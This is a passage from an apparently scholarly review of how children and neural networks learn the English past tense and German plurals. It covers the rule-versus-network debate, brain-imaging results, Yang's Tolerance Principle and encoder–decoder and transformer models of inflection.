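Pinker and Ullman debated this evidence with McClelland and Patterson in a 2002 issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. McClelland and Patterson listed opposing predictions, and the table below compares the main ones with the evidence.

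| Question | Rule and memory | Single network | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do children acquire the regular ending? | Suddenly | Gradually | Three children took about a year to use it fairly reliably |
| Does a verb's sound affect its regular form? | No | Yes | Prasada and Pinker found no effect after allowing for odd-sounding verbs; Albright and Hayes found one |
| Does a verb's meaning affect its regular form? | No | Yes | Ramscar's readers chose between *-ed* and an irregular form by meaning; Pinker's group found that grammatical origin mattered and meaning did not |
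| Can damage affect regular verbs alone? | Yes | Only through a problem with sounds | FCL and the Parkinson's patients did worse on regular verbs; in Bird's study, matching the sounds removed the difference in completing sentences and repeating words, but not in reading aloud |

The "rule and memory" column gives McClelland and Patterson's reading of the theory. Pinker and Ullman did not fully share this reading, because they allowed that some regular forms are stored in memory.

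Pinker predicted that learning would be sudden, with a "Eureka" moment when a child works out the rule. Marcus and colleagues pointed out that Adam went from never using the past-tense ending to always using it within three months, around the time of his first overregularization. The psychologist James Hoeffner rechecked the transcripts and found that the 100 per cent figure came from only eight verbs. Over a six-month period around the same error, Adam's use of the ending rose from 24 to 44 per cent. Once Hoeffner allowed for age, the date of a child's first overregularization did not help to predict how often that child used the ending. Gradual use does not rule out sudden discovery, though, because a child could work out a rule in a moment and still take a year to apply it reliably.

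McClelland and Patterson also argued that the rule-and-memory account leaves out how regular the irregular verbs are. Of 181 irregular past tenses, 59 per cent end in *t* or *d*, as regular ones do. *Kept* and *told* add the regular ending and differ from regular forms only in changing the vowel. Nearly all the others, such as *sang*, keep the verb's consonants. Only *be*, *go* and verbs built on them, such as *forgo*, change completely. A network can produce *kept* with the connections it uses for *stepped*, plus an adjustment to the vowel, but knowing the regular pattern doesn't help if *kept* comes whole from memory.

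The resemblance may also have a historical explanation. Pinker and Ullman suggested that an irregular form arises when learners memorise a complex word whole instead of analysing it into a stem and an ending. Old endings would then survive inside stored words, as the *t* may have done in *kept*, however speakers process them today.

McClelland and Patterson conceded that a different kind of rule theory could fit all their evidence. If rules grew stronger with experience, responded to sound and meaning, and worked alongside knowledge of particular words, experiments might not be able to tell them apart from a network.

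### Conflicting brain scans

Brain imaging seemed to offer a more direct test because it could show whether regular and irregular verbs activate different areas in healthy people. Westermann and Jones (2021) reviewed the results in *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense* and found that nearly every study reported a difference, but the differences were not consistent across studies.

Many supporters of the dual-mechanism account associate grammar with Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. One MEG study found more activity there for regular verbs than for irregular verbs. A later study with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, found equal activity for both. Both research teams interpreted their results as support for two mechanisms. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the brain, was more active for regular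 verbs in one study and for irregular verbs in two others.

Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. In an early scanning study, Jaeger and colleagues presented all the regular verbs together and all the irregular ones together. Participants could have got into the habit of adding *-ed* during the regular block, which would produce a difference in brain activity whatever the underlying mechanism. The choice of verbs matters too. Desai and colleagues found areas that were more active for regular verbs, but none remained when they compared verbs of similar phonological complexity.

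### Scanning an artificial network

Westermann and Jones then simulated a brain scan of a network whose workings they knew. The network received the sounds of a verb and produced its past tense through two pathways, one running directly from input to output and the other passing through hidden units. Each hidden unit responded to a group of similar-sounding verbs, and only the most active unit affected the output.

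The indirect pathway started with almost no hidden units. Whenever learning stalled, the training procedure added three hidden units next to the one with the most accumulated error. It added most of them where similar-sounding verbs form their past tenses differently, as *sink/sank* and *blink/blinked* do. After training on 1,271 verbs, 111 of them irregular, the networks had about 361 hidden units each and made no errors on those verbs.

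Westermann and Jones measured how much activity flowed through each pathway, as a counterpart to an fMRI signal. For every connection, they multiplied the weight by the sending unit's activity and took the absolute value, then added up the results. The table gives one network's averages for all verbs and for 76 verbs from Desai's matched list.

| Pathway | All verbs: regular | All verbs: irregular | Matched verbs: regular | Matched verbs: irregular |
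|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 864 | 844 | 799 | 853 |
| Indirect | 21 | 76 | 31 | 59 |

When all verbs were compared, regular verbs used the direct pathway slightly more than irregular verbs did, and irregular verbs used the indirect pathway much more. In a brain scan this would look like a double dissociation, even though every verb used both pathways and nothing in the training marked a verb as regular. As in Desai's study, the extra activity for regular verbs disappeared when regular and irregular verbs were matched in complexity.

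The frequency of a verb's past tense was the best predictor of activity in the indirect pathway. During training, the network added units for common verbs, which caused many small errors, and for verbs whose similar-sounding neighbours inflect differently. So *look*, *ask* and *use* behaved like typical irregular verbs, while *sweep* and *creep* behaved more like regular ones. Westermann and Jones predict that in brain scans, common regular and irregular verbs will share regions, and most differences between the two types will appear among rare verbs.

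They also tested whether a verb's regularity helped predict the network's activity. Including it significantly improved the prediction for the indirect pathway, raising the explained variation by about six percentage points. A researcher who saw only the activity could easily have concluded that the network had a separate store for irregular verbs.

### From a dissociation to a mechanism

Two separate mechanisms would produce a dissociation, but the network shows that a dissociation can appear without them, so inferring a rule from the patients' results needs further support. Holland and colleagues point out that patients' "spared" verbs are seldom fully spared. FCL scored 69 per cent on irregular verbs, far above the 20 per cent on regular ones but well below the 96 per cent scored by healthy people of similar age and education. According to the review *Mental Time Travel and Time Reference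 Difficulties in Alzheimer’s Disease*, later studies of patients have not found the double dissociation consistently.

A genuine double dissociation would still be evidence against a network with no internal division, because some patients would have more trouble with regular verbs than with irregular ones. Pinker and Ullman noted that damage to an undivided network has the opposite effect, unless the network is unrealistically small. Joanisse and Seidenberg's network and Westermann and Jones's are both divided, and each has a part that deals with particular words or small groups of words. That makes them more like the dual-mechanism account than the 1986 network was, though neither contains a symbol for "verb" or an instruction to add *-ed*.

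Invented verbs may be a better way to tell these accounts apart. Joanisse and Seidenberg held that people can inflect a new verb only by analogy with the sounds of known ones. Pinker and Ullman took this to imply that a patient who can still form *plammed* from *plam* should also be able to extend an irregular pattern, as in *splung*. They reported instead that patients with word-finding trouble like JLU's added *-ed* to new verbs almost normally but rarely produced forms like *splung*.

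## From 2005: How many exceptions a productive rule allows

Any account that includes a rule has to explain how a child finds it. Children learning English hear *walked*, but they also hear *sang* and *rang*, and nothing in the speech marks one pattern as general and the other as a set of words to memorise. The linguist Charles Yang sketched an answer in *On productivity* (2005) and developed it in a book, *The Price of Linguistic Productivity* (2016). In his account, the child counts how many different words follow a pattern and how many do not. Albright and Hayes gave each rule a score between 0 and 1, but for Yang a rule is either productive or not.

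His Tolerance Principle sets the boundary. Suppose a rule could apply to N words that a child knows, and e of them are exceptions. The rule is productive if

e ≤ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. If there are more exceptions than this, the child memorises the words one by one and does not extend the pattern to new ones.

### Where the formula comes from

Yang assumes that speakers check the exceptions before they apply a rule, and that they check them one at a time, starting with the most frequent. To say *walked*, a speaker would run through *went*, *said*, *came* and every other irregular verb, fail to find *walk*, and then add *-ed*. Without a rule, the speaker would search a single list of all verbs, again in order of frequency. The child adopts whichever arrangement is faster on average:

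1. By Zipf's law, the second most common word in a text occurs about half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The word at rank r therefore accounts for 1/(r × H) of all uses, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N.
2. In a full list, the word at rank r takes r steps to find. Multiplying r by 1/(r × H) gives 1/H for every word, so the average search takes N/H steps.
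3. With a rule, every regular word takes e steps, because all the exceptions come first. An exception takes e/h steps on average, by the reasoning in step 2, where h is the same kind of sum up to 1/e.
4. If exceptions make up e/N of all uses, the average with a rule is (e/N) × (e/h) + (1 − e/N) × e.
5. The limit is the value of e at which the two averages are equal. For large N, H is close to ln N and the limit is close to N/ln N.

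With 100 words, H is 5.19 and a full list takes 19.3 steps on average. A rule takes 9.3 steps with 10 exceptions, 17.1 with 20 and 23.3 with 30, so it starts to take more steps than the full list somewhere between 20 and 30 exceptions.

| Words the rule could apply to | Most exceptions allowed | Share of the words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 43% |
| 100 | 21.7 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 144.8 | 14% |

The share of exceptions a rule can tolerate falls as vocabulary grows. Words at the bottom of a long list are rare, so adding more hardly slows the average search, whereas each added exception delays every regular word. A child who knows few words can therefore accept a rule that someone with a larger vocabulary would have to reject. Yang suggests this may help explain why children learn languages better than adults.

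### When children start to say *goed*

In English, a small vocabulary has a disadvantage too, because so many of the commonest verbs are irregular. Yang ranked the past-tense verbs in five million words of speech to North American children:

| Most frequent verbs | Irregular | Most exceptions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54 | 21.7 |
| 200 | 76 | 37.7 |
| 500 | 103 | 80.5 |
| 800 | 121 | 119.7 |
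| 1,022 | 127 | 147.5 |

A child who learned verbs in this order would learn the rule only after 823 verbs, 122 of them irregular. Until then the child would memorise *walked* just as it memorises *went*, and would make no errors like *goed*. A simple majority of regular verbs is not enough, since they already make up 62 per cent of the top 200, where the rule is not yet productive.

Children cannot be waiting until they know 823 verbs, because even the three-year-olds with the largest vocabularies know only just over 1,000 words of all kinds, as Yang notes in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle* (2018). A fairer test counts the verbs a particular child had used by the time of the first error. Adam had used 300 verbs, 57 of them irregular, when he said *feeled*, and the limit for 300 verbs is 52.6 exceptions. Eve had used 163 verbs, 49 of them irregular, when she said *falled*, and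 the limit for 163 is 32.

Under the principle, both children should have been below the limit, but both were above it. Yang's explanation is that recordings miss rare verbs, which are mostly regular. For Adam, 31 missing regular verbs would be enough, which is plausible. Eve would need 113, almost as many as the 114 on record. Yang argues that the recordings missed more of Eve's vocabulary because she used a new word every 12 words, compared with every 19 for Adam. But her sample was a third the length of his, and new words come faster in a shorter sample.

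Plurals fit the limit on exceptions better. Only 6 of the 100 most frequent plural nouns in the same speech are irregular, and the ending *-s* stays within the limit at every vocabulary size. Adam said *peoples* three months before he said *feeled*. By then he had used 431 nouns, 10 of them irregular, against a limit of 71. The frequency of the endings cannot explain this order, because the children's parents used more past-tense forms than plurals. However, a network that responds to the proportion of regular words would predict the same order.

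The principle also allows an irregular pattern to be productive for a while. Among the 500 most frequent verbs, five rhyme with *sing*. Three of them follow the pattern *ring–rang*, *sing–sang* and *spring–sprang*, while *bring* and *swing* do not. The principle allows three exceptions among five verbs, so a child at this stage could say *brang*. Among the 800 most frequent verbs, eight rhyme with *sing* and five of those are exceptions. The limit for eight verbs is still three, so the pattern is no longer productive. In transcripts of North American children's speech, Yang found *brought* 95 times, *brang* or *brung* 9 times and *bringed* 6 times.

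The account is less successful for adults. Seven of 14 such verbs in a corpus of spoken American English follow *swung*. The other seven are exceptions, and the limit is five, so the account predicts that adults will not extend the pattern. Yet half of Berko's adults gave *bang* or *bung* for *bing*. Yang attributes this to complications of the wug test. He may be right, but a yes-or-no threshold cannot explain why adults extend irregular patterns more readily to some invented verbs than to others.

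### German, one class at a time

Yang applied the same count to 458 nouns from speech to German children. The limit is 74 exceptions, and the most common ending, *-(e)n*, has 286. When no rule passes, he proposes, the learner divides the words into smaller classes and tries again. Gender and final sound are the obvious ways to divide German nouns:

| Class of noun | Number | Main plural | Exceptions | Most allowed |
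|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 166 | *-(e)n* | 20 | 32.5 |
| Other nouns in unstressed *-el*, *-er*, *-en* | 83 | no ending | 6 | 18.8 |
| Other nouns in unstressed *-e* | 11 | *-n* | 0 | 4.6 |
| Remaining masculine nouns | 129 | *-e* | 22 | 26.5 |
| One-syllable neuter nouns with *a*, *o* or *u* | 22 | *-er* with umlaut | 6 | 7.1 |
| Remaining neuter nouns | 46 | *-e* | 16 | 12.0 |

Every class except the last passes. Yang expects that one to pass once the child knows a few more neuter nouns, because the child will keep learning new ones with *-e* but will soon know all those with *-er*.

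The result agrees with Clark's view that German has several regular endings, and children's errors also support that view. In a corpus study by Hilke Elsen, 93 of 143 plural errors involved *-(e)n* and only 23 involved *-s*. Yang makes *-s* the default because it is not restricted by gender or sound, but in his ordering feminine nouns take *-(e)n* and other nouns take *-e* if nothing more specific applies, so *-s* never applies to a noun with a gender. The ordering therefore wrongly predicts that the plural of *GmbH*, which is feminine, is *GmbHen* rather than *GmbHs*. Yang says that children presumably learn about abbreviations, names and the like later. His account explains how a rare ending could survive as a rule, but not yet how speakers know when to use it.

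Dividing words into classes also makes the principle easier to satisfy, because small classes can have proportionally more exceptions and an analyst can keep dividing until a rule passes. To guard against this, Yang requires that children already know the distinction used to divide the words. German children, for example, mark gender correctly about 80 per cent of the time before they are three. The linguist Hans-Olav Enger objected in 2022 that children may learn a noun's gender partly from its plural, which would make the argument circular. *A User's Defense of the Tolerance Principle* (Yang 2023) replies that the articles *der*, *die* and *das* are a much more frequent clue to gender, and that sound alone determines the plural of over 60 per cent of the nouns. It also cites a computer program by Caleb Belth and colleagues that finds the classes without a linguist's help.

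If every rule has too many exceptions to be productive, even after the words have split into classes, speakers should have no way to inflect a word they have not memorised. Yang uses this to explain gaps such as the missing participle of *stride*. The neural networks in Beser's *Falling Through the Gaps* (2021) supplied forms even for Russian verbs that have such gaps for native speakers.

### Nine invented nouns

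Real vocabularies are hard to count, so Schuler, Yang and Newport, in *Testing the Tolerance Principle* (2016), taught people a made-up language with nine nouns, for which the limit is 4.1 exceptions. In one version, five nouns formed their plural with *ka* and the other four each had its own ending. In the other, three nouns took *ka* and six each had its own ending. The learners were 15 children, aged five to eight, and 20 adults. They heard 72 sentences, each with a picture of one or more objects, and then had to give the plurals of six new nouns.

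| | *ka* on new nouns: children | *ka* on new nouns: adults | *ka* in the plurals they heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five nouns with *ka*, four exceptions | 91.7% | 65.0% | 75% |
| Three nouns with *ka*, six exceptions | 16.9% | 51.7% | 58.3% |

Six of the seven children in the first group used *ka* every time, but only one of the eight in the second group did. The nouns with *ka* were the most frequent in both versions, so *ka* was the most common ending even in the version where the children did not extend it. Adults used *ka* about as often as they had heard it, and their two groups did not differ significantly. Schuler and colleagues suggest that adults may fall back on matching frequencies when they have only a few words to keep track of.

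The groups were small, and the children may simply have extended whatever ending most nouns took, since five nouns out of nine are a majority and three are not. An experiment by Emond and Shi, which Yang cites in his 2023 reply, distinguishes the two explanations. Infants of 14 months heard 16 examples, of which either 11 or 10 followed a new word order. Both are majorities, but the limit for 16 examples is 5.8 exceptions, so the infants should generalise with five exceptions but not with six. They generalised the new order when 11 examples followed it but not when 10 did.

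### The disputed assumptions

These experiments support the formula better than they support its derivation. In the version with five regular nouns, the children used the rule even though, as Yang noticed, memorising every noun would have been faster. If the nouns had followed Zipf's law exactly, a full list would have taken 3.2 steps on average and the rule 3.7, because the children would have had to check the four rarest nouns before applying the rule to the five most common.

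English verbs raise the opposite problem. If the exceptions are the most common words, using a rule is never slower than searching a full list, because the speaker searches the same words in the same order and can stop sooner. By that reasoning, *-ed* should be productive almost from the start. Yang argues that the limit on exceptions hardly changes when they are all in the more frequent half of the words, but it disappears when they are the most common words of all.

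He also concedes that ln N is a poor substitute for H when N is small. For two words, the formula allows 2.9 exceptions. For nine, using H instead lowers the limit from 4.1 to 3.2, which would contradict the children's behaviour. He did not need to concede this, because a rule with four exceptions is still faster than the list, at 3.1 steps against 3.2, when we compare the two search times directly using exact sums.

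Yang concludes that children ignore how often they hear each word and track only how many words follow the rule and how many do not. He speculates that the mind keeps words in a ranked list and treats the ranks as if they were frequencies. That would explain why the formula also worked in an experiment by Koulaguina and Shi in which every word was equally common. But if children ignore real frequencies, a rule that passes the test may not save them time, and saving time was the reason for the formula.

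Eva Wittenberg and Ray Jackendoff, Vsevolod Kapatsinski, and Goldberg (2018), in *The sufficiency principle hyperinflates the price of productivity*, have also criticised the one-at-a-time search. According to Yang, they could not reconcile it with a brain that does many things in parallel. He answers that people show one-at-a-time effects in memory and counting, whatever the brain is doing underneath, and that his critics should explain these effects. The sufficiency principle in Goldberg's title is a companion to the first principle, and Yang (2018) sets it out in *Three Equations*. Under it, words whose behaviour the child does not yet know count against a rule just as exceptions do.

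Yang's evidence from language is more limited. German adults produced irregular participles 37 milliseconds faster than regular ones of similar frequency, and children produced them 105 milliseconds faster. This suggests that people look for exceptions before they apply a rule, as Pinker and Prince's blocking account also assumes, but it does not show that they check the exceptions one by one. Yang calls the direct evidence tentative and advises other researchers to use the principle "until it breaks."

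## 2018–2022: Encoder–decoder networks tested on English verbs and German nouns

Most networks of the 1990s could not take in or produce words of arbitrary length. Some forced every verb into a fixed template, and others, such as Nakisa and Hahn's, picked a plural type from a list without producing the plural. In 1995 Gert Westermann and Rainer Goebel tried German participles on a recurrent network, which goes through a word sound by sound and keeps a running summary. Even with an extra memory for irregular verbs, it failed to learn some verbs in its training list, including *sein/gewesen* ("be/been"). Such networks were hard to train at the time. By the mid-2010s machine translation researchers had a recurrent design that trained reliably, and Kirov and Cotterell used it to reopen the argument of 1988.

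### How one sequence of sounds becomes another

The design joins two recurrent networks. The encoder reads the verb, and the decoder writes out its past tense. For *walk*, this works as follows:

1. Each speech sound has its own list of 300 numbers, called an embedding. The numbers start out random and change during training. Kirov and Cotterell gave the network no information about which sounds are voiced or nasal.
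2. The encoder goes through the three sounds of *walk* in both directions and updates a state, another list of numbers, after each one. This leaves one state per sound, which reflects that sound and the rest of the word around it.
3. The decoder writes one sound at a time. Before each sound it computes a weight for every encoder state and takes the weighted average of the states. The weights add up to 1. This step is called attention. Just before the decoder writes the *k* of *walked*, the weights might be 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95, so that the average is almost the same as the state for *k*.
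4. From this average and its own state, which depends on the sounds written so far, the decoder computes a score for every sound and for a marker that ends the word.
5. It writes a sound and repeats the process until it writes the end marker.

A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a sound = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all sounds and the end marker)

Suppose that after the *k*, the sound *t* has a score of 4, *d* has 1, the end marker has 0 and everything else is far below. Then *t* has a probability of about 0.94, *d* about 0.05 and the end marker about 0.02. The probability of a whole past tense is the product of the probabilities at each step. *Walked* takes five steps, one for each of its four sounds and one for the end marker. If the right choice has a probability of 0.98 at each step, the word has a probability of 0.98^5, or about 0.90. Training adjusts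 all the weights by backpropagation to raise the probability of the correct past tense.

### Which objections of 1988 it answers

Encoder–decoder networks read a word as a sequence of individual sounds, instead of the overlapping triples that Rumelhart and McClelland used. Because the encoder reads the sounds in order, the Oykangand words for "straight" and "ramrod straight" get different representations. *Slit* and *silt* use the same four embeddings, so the network no longer treats them as unrelated. The decoder can build any string of sounds and assign it an exact probability, so researchers don't have to supply candidate past tenses for each verb, as Rumelhart and McClelland did.

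Pinker and Prince had also complained that the 1986 network had to learn to copy a verb feature by feature. Attention makes copying much easier, since the decoder can use the encoder's state for whichever sound comes next. But the network still has to learn to copy each sound. A sound that never occurred in training has a random embedding, so the network may not copy it, whereas a rule that adds an ending to "the verb" would.

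Another objection was that separate networks would have to relearn the same facts about English pronunciation for every ending. Kirov and Cotterell trained a single network to produce four forms of each verb (the past tense, the past participle, and the *-ing* and *-s* forms), using a tag in the input to mark which form they wanted. It reached about the same accuracy as a network trained on past tenses alone, but in fewer passes through the data, which suggests that what it learned about one ending helped with the others.

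Two objections remain. A network that receives only sounds still cannot tell *ring* from *wring*. Kirov and Cotterell replied that a tag could separate the two words, as it separates the four verb forms, and that the rule learner Pinker and Prince sketched could not separate them either. The network could probably learn patterns that no language has, such as reversing every word, though some might take it longer than others. Kirov and Cotterell left this question for future research. They also declined to argue about whether the network contains rules, since in their view any system that learns predictable patterns may count as rule-governed. They asked instead whether it learned the right patterns and whether its errors resembled human ones.

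### Accuracy on real verbs

They used 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, and trained the network on a random 80 per cent. Each verb appeared once per pass through the training data, regardless of how common it is in speech. They gave the same verbs to Albright and Hayes's rule learner. The table shows the percentage of correct past tenses, where "new" verbs are those in the final test set.

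| | Regular, trained | Regular, new | Irregular, trained | Irregular, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, past tense only | 99.9 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 28.6 |
| Network, four verb forms | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 28.6 |
| Rule learner | 99.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This is far better than the 1986 network, which gave the correct form as its only answer for 67 per cent of new regular verbs. It also shows that one network can learn almost every irregular verb while adding the regular ending to nearly all new verbs. The rule learner's top answer was never an irregular form, even for verbs in its training list.

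The errors were also more plausible than *membled*. Every error on a new irregular verb was an overregularization, such as *throwed*. The few errors on new regular verbs changed a vowel, as in *thun* for *thinned* and *drooled* for *drawled*. The network got five new irregular verbs right, but three of them (*retold*, *partook* and *withdrew*) contain a verb from its training data. Of the other two, *slung* follows the pattern of *flung* and *clung*, and *forsook* resembles *took*.

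Kirov and Cotterell did not find the large U-shaped dip that Rumelhart and McClelland had reported. They did find smaller ups and downs in individual verbs, like those in Plunkett and Marchman's networks, although the training list never changed. The network's past tense of *fly* was *flied* on the 6th pass through the list, *flew* on the 31st, *flied* again on the 40th, and a form that rhymes with *day* on the 42nd. It then alternated between *flied* and *flew* until it settled on *flew* at the 70th. Not every irregular verb behaved like this. Children also go back and forth between forms, but the resemblance is loose because the network was trained on more than 3,000 different verbs on every pass, far more than a young child knows.

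For invented verbs, Kirov and Cotterell compared the network's probability for each past tense with the share of Albright and Hayes's participants who had produced it. They used a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the verbs in the two lists. The network's correlation was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 for the rule learner. They concluded that the network deserved a place as a research tool in the study of language.

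### The same network, trained again

Kirov and Cotterell's correlations came from a single network trained from random starting weights. Corkery and colleagues trained the network 20 times with different starting weights, ten times on the original verb list and ten times on Albright and Hayes's longer list, which adds 50 irregular verbs, including *do/did*. Every network learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but the correlation with the past tenses people gave to made-up verbs ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's 2018 figures were at the high end of both ranges.

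The training explains much of this instability. The network learns one correct past tense per verb, so it usually gives one form of an invented verb more than 98 per cent of the probability. A ranking of regular forms then depends on tiny differences, such as 0.991 for one verb and 0.989 for another, which a different random start can easily reverse.

Corkery and colleagues therefore checked, verb by verb, whether the network's five most probable answers included every past tense that Albright and Hayes had proposed. For *nold*, these were *nolded*, *neld* and an unchanged *nold*. One network gave *nolded* a probability of 0.987, followed by *nelt*, *neelded*, *nelded* and *neld*, so it missed *nold*. On the longer list, the networks passed this test for only 39 to 47 per cent of the verbs. They nearly always agreed on the most probable form, but very rarely on the second.

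If people's percentages come from pooling individuals who each gave one answer, the network could be defended by treating each trained copy as one participant, not as the average speaker. Corkery and colleagues trained 50 networks, drew 100 past tenses per verb from each and pooled the results. Most of the implausible runners-up disappeared, because no two networks shared them. The pooled networks produced irregular forms for the same broad groups of verbs as people did, but too often. For four verbs, they gave an irregular form more often than the regular one. People did so for only one verb, *chind*, which they left unchanged, whereas the networks gave *chound*.

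The comparison with the rule learner came out differently under rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, and linear correlation, which also depends on how far apart they are. The table gives both. The single-network figures are averages over ten runs.

| People's responses | Correlation | Forms | Rule learner | Single network | 50 networks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
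| Produced | Rank | Regular | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Produced | Rank | Irregular | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Produced | Linear | Regular | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Produced | Linear | Irregular | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Rated | Rank | Regular | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Rated | Rank | Irregular | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Rated | Linear | Regular | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Rated | Linear | Irregular | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

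The rule learner performs best in six of the eight rows, and the pooled networks perform best in the other two, including the first. Kirov and Cotterell had reported only the first two rows. Measured by rank correlation, pooling improves the results for regular forms and worsens them for irregular ones.

Corkery and colleagues then tested whether 100 training passes were too many. After only ten, the correlations were higher, at 0.47 for regular and 0.50 for irregular forms, and the probabilities were less lopsided. But at that stage the networks produced the correct past tense for only 6.5 per cent of the real irregular verbs, so they could not serve as models of adult speakers, who know forms such as *went*. Training by how often each verb occurs in text, which gives irregular verbs more weight, did not raise the correlations.

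### More irregular verbs in the training

Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, asked the same questions about the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. A transformer uses attention to relate every sound of a word directly to every other, instead of passing a summary from sound to sound, and marks each sound's position with an extra code. Ma and Gao first cleaned the list of verbs, finding 14 whose label did not match the past tense given, such as *dreamed*, marked irregular, and 32 that have both a regular and an irregular past tense. Because English has so few irregular verbs, decisions about how to treat such cases can noticeably affect a score.

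They then varied the mixture of verbs in the training and tested each version on 60 new regular and 20 new irregular verbs. These are the results, in percentages, for the plainest version of their model:

| Training | Irregular share of examples | Regular, new | Irregular, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each verb once | 4% | 97.0 | 2.0 |
| Each verb as often as in text | 31% | 98.0 | 11.0 |
| Irregular verbs as often as in text, regular verbs once | 92% | 95.7 | 22.0 |
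| 129 irregular and 283 regular verbs per pass | 31% | 77.0 | 21.0 |
| 129 irregular and 129 regular verbs per pass | 50% | 72.7 | 23.0 |
| 129 irregular and 48 regular verbs per pass | 73% | 58.7 | 32.0 |

Even when 92 per cent of the examples were irregular, the network put the right regular ending on nearly every new regular verb, because thousands of different verbs still took that ending. When Ma and Gao cut the number of different regular verbs per pass, accuracy fell steeply. This fits Plunkett and Marchman's view that a pattern becomes general when many different verbs follow it. However, the drop may also reflect less training, since the versions with few verbs per pass saw only about 18,000 to 41,000 examples in total, compared with about four million for the version that followed the frequencies in text.

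In some versions the network first wrote a label, "regular" or "irregular", and then the past tense. When Ma and Gao corrected the label by hand, accuracy on new irregular verbs rose from 10 to 54 per cent in one version. The network could often produce a suitable irregular pattern but had classed the verb as regular. Such errors made up 90 per cent of the 3,068 on irregular verbs. Errors on regular verbs were much rarer, but 92 of the 251 were failures to copy, such as dropping the *l* of *unleash*. Copying was still not automatic, even though half of the versions had a special mechanism for it.

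Ma and Gao found that the number of different verbs mattered to the transformer, and took this as a sign that it forms some abstract category of "regular". That inference is weak, because Marchman and Plunkett's small network was also sensitive to the number of different verbs, and it had no symbol for a category. A learner that adds up the evidence from many different examples will behave this way with or without such a symbol.

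They found that the linear correlation between the network's regular forms and people's ranged from −0.19 to 0.70 across all their versions. Among the versions trained on a changed mixture of regular and irregular verbs, the one with equal numbers of each matched people best overall, but it got more than a quarter of new regular verbs wrong. Corkery and colleagues had found the same conflict between getting real verbs right and matching people on invented ones. The transformers' answers for each verb also varied less than people's. Every invented verb except *nace* got an irregular past tense from at least a few participants, while the balanced network gave only regular forms for 36 of the 58.

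### What German speakers write

A network that adds -ed to new English verbs may only be extending the most frequent pattern, so McCurdy and colleagues turned to the German plural. Marcus and colleagues had predicted that networks would wrongly extend the most frequent German plural ending. Speaker data from published studies were averaged, mixed the three genders or were not available, so McCurdy and colleagues collected their own.

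McCurdy and colleagues showed 150 German speakers Marcus's 24 invented nouns, each with the neuter article, as in *das Bral*. They chose the neuter because speakers have no strong favourite ending for short neuter nouns, which should make the task hard for a network. The participants wrote a plural for every noun and then rated eight possible plurals of each from 1 to 5.

The network had the same design as Kirov and Cotterell's, but it worked with letters, since German spelling is close to pronunciation. It also received a tag for the noun's gender. McCurdy and colleagues trained it 25 times on nouns from a list of 11,243. It gave the right plural for 88.8 per cent of the real nouns they had held back. The table compares it with the speakers on the invented nouns.

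| Ending | Speakers wrote: rhyming | Speakers wrote: non-rhyming | Speakers' rating: rhyming | Speakers' rating: non-rhyming | Network: rhyming | Network: non-rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-e* | 45.3% | 44.7% | 3.53 | 3.51 | 68.3% | 91.7% |
| *-(e)n* | 25.0% | 34.7% | 3.73 | 3.84 | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| *-er* | 17.4% | 6.7% | 3.08 | 3.06 | 21.7% | 2.7% |
| *-s* | 4.2% | 6.4% | 2.39 | 2.52 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
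| none | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.24 | 2.38 | 0% | 0% |

Both the speakers and the network used *-e* most often. On nouns that don't rhyme with any existing German word, such as *Fnöhk* or *Plaupf*, speakers used *-(e)n* more and *-s* slightly more than on rhyming nouns, while the network used *-e* almost exclusively. McCurdy and colleagues interpreted the network's responses as the behavior that Marcus and colleagues had predicted for networks. The speakers' responses didn't fit the theory of a single default either, because *-(e)n* increased the most on unfamiliar nouns. In the larger test by Zaretsky and colleagues, *-(e)n* and *-s* had increased the most, about equally.

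The network's choice was reasonable. Although *-e* is not the most common ending in German overall, 52 per cent of the neuter nouns in the list take it, as do 73 per cent of the nouns that rhyme with the invented ones. Only 3 per cent of neuter nouns take *-(e)n*, yet speakers gave that ending 30 per cent of the time. The network followed the statistics of written German more closely than the speakers did. Perhaps people hear more variation than a dictionary records. McCurdy and colleagues mention that northern speakers say *Mädels* ("girls") where some southern ones say *Mädeln*. Training a network on one correct plural per noun does not encourage it to spread its answers across several endings.

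Speakers' answers also differed between the two tasks. They wrote *-e* most often but rated *-(e)n* highest, and in a third of cases they rated some other plural above the one they had written. Whether a model resembles the speakers therefore depends partly on whether it is compared with their written plurals or their ratings. The network's less probable answers are no better a guide to the ratings, because after the first choice they soon stop being German plurals. One run's top five plurals for *Spert* were *Sperte*, *Spelte*, *Spente*, *Sperten* and *Fspern*.

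### Looking for the cues

A network's answers do not reveal which properties of a word it uses. Corkery and colleagues examined the encoder's states for English verbs and found that verbs with similar endings, such as *strip*, *grip* and *trip*, lay close together. When they trained a network on words spelled backwards, it grouped verbs by their first sounds, which were the original endings. The decoder's states also fell into three groups matching the three pronunciations of *-ed*, although the network had no information about which sounds are voiced. However, the network gave *stup* as the past tense of the invented verb *stip*, even though *stip* lay among regular verbs.

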